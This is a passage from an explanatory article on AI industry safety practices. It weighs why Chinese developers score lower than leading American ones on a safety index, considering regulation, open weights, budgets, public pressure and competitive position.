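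Government action may replace some of the weakened pledges. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. If such measures spread, American developers will rely more on government to decide what is too dangerous, as Chinese developers already do.

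### Why the gap exists

Common explanations for the differences in safety practices are that Chinese companies rely on regulation, have smaller safety budgets, release open weights and face less public pressure. Some of these explanations have much stronger evidence than others.

#### Regulation

This explanation best fits the grades. Chinese companies do well on practices the law specifically requires, such as labelling, and badly on those it doesn't, such as tests for biological weapons. Western companies also respond to the law. The institute links their fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

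Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws existed, so regulation cannot be the whole cause. Mistral, based in the European Union, came last despite the EU's strict AI rules, so what a law requires seems to matter more than how strict it is. DeepSeek scored barely half as much as Zhipu under the same national rules, which suggests that a company's own choices matter too.

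#### Open weights

Meta's tests of its closed model Muse Spark show why an open-weight developer might avoid publishing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Without safeguards, the model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower, so it could release the model. Most of those safeguards would no longer work once users downloaded the weights, so an open-weight developer with the same test result would have to withhold the weights or publish them alongside evidence that they were dangerous.

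The index offers some support for the explanation that open weights discourage disclosure. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral had all released the weights of their flagships, and their scores averaged 0.56. Meta's score rose in the edition in which its flagship was closed, although a change of leadership may also have helped. But closed weights don't by themselves lead to disclosure. Alibaba, the main counterexample, didn't release the weights of Qwen3.5-Max and still got an F for risk assessment.

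#### Budgets

A shortage of money is a poor explanation for most of the missing safety practices, though it could explain why a startup runs no large trials with human volunteers. Publishing a whistleblower policy costs almost nothing. Anthropic used 11 experts for one part of its biological and chemical testing of Claude Opus 4.7, and a company that can train a frontier model can probably afford a similar exercise.

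The scores don't follow wealth closely either. Alibaba is far larger than Zhipu but scored almost the same, and xAI failed even though one of the world's richest people backs it. Computing power is a more plausible constraint than money, because a long test of an agent uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. This remains a guess without figures for how much computing power each company gives to safety.

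#### Public pressure

American developers face lawsuits, criticism from employees and campaigns by advocacy groups, while the known pressure on Chinese developers comes more from the authorities. For instance, a national cybersecurity centre publicly named Zhipu's chatbot for collecting more personal information than users had authorised.

Public and legal pressure has not reliably improved safety practices at Western companies. xAI's score fell by almost half while it faced worldwide criticism and a class action over sexualised images of children made with Grok. The biggest American lawsuits have concerned suicide, violence and children's safety, so they give companies little direct reason to test their models for biological weapons risks or deception. The gap between Chinese developers and the American leaders is widest on those tests.

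#### Position in the race

How advanced a company's models are may also affect its safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had built many of the most capable models when they developed their testing programmes, so they could not wait for others to discover new dangers. A developer a few months behind can first look at what happened with the leaders' models. This would help explain why Meta, xAI and Mistral also scored far below the top three. It would also mean that being behind becomes a weaker excuse as Chinese models catch up. In hacking, they have nearly done so, with a gap of about four months.
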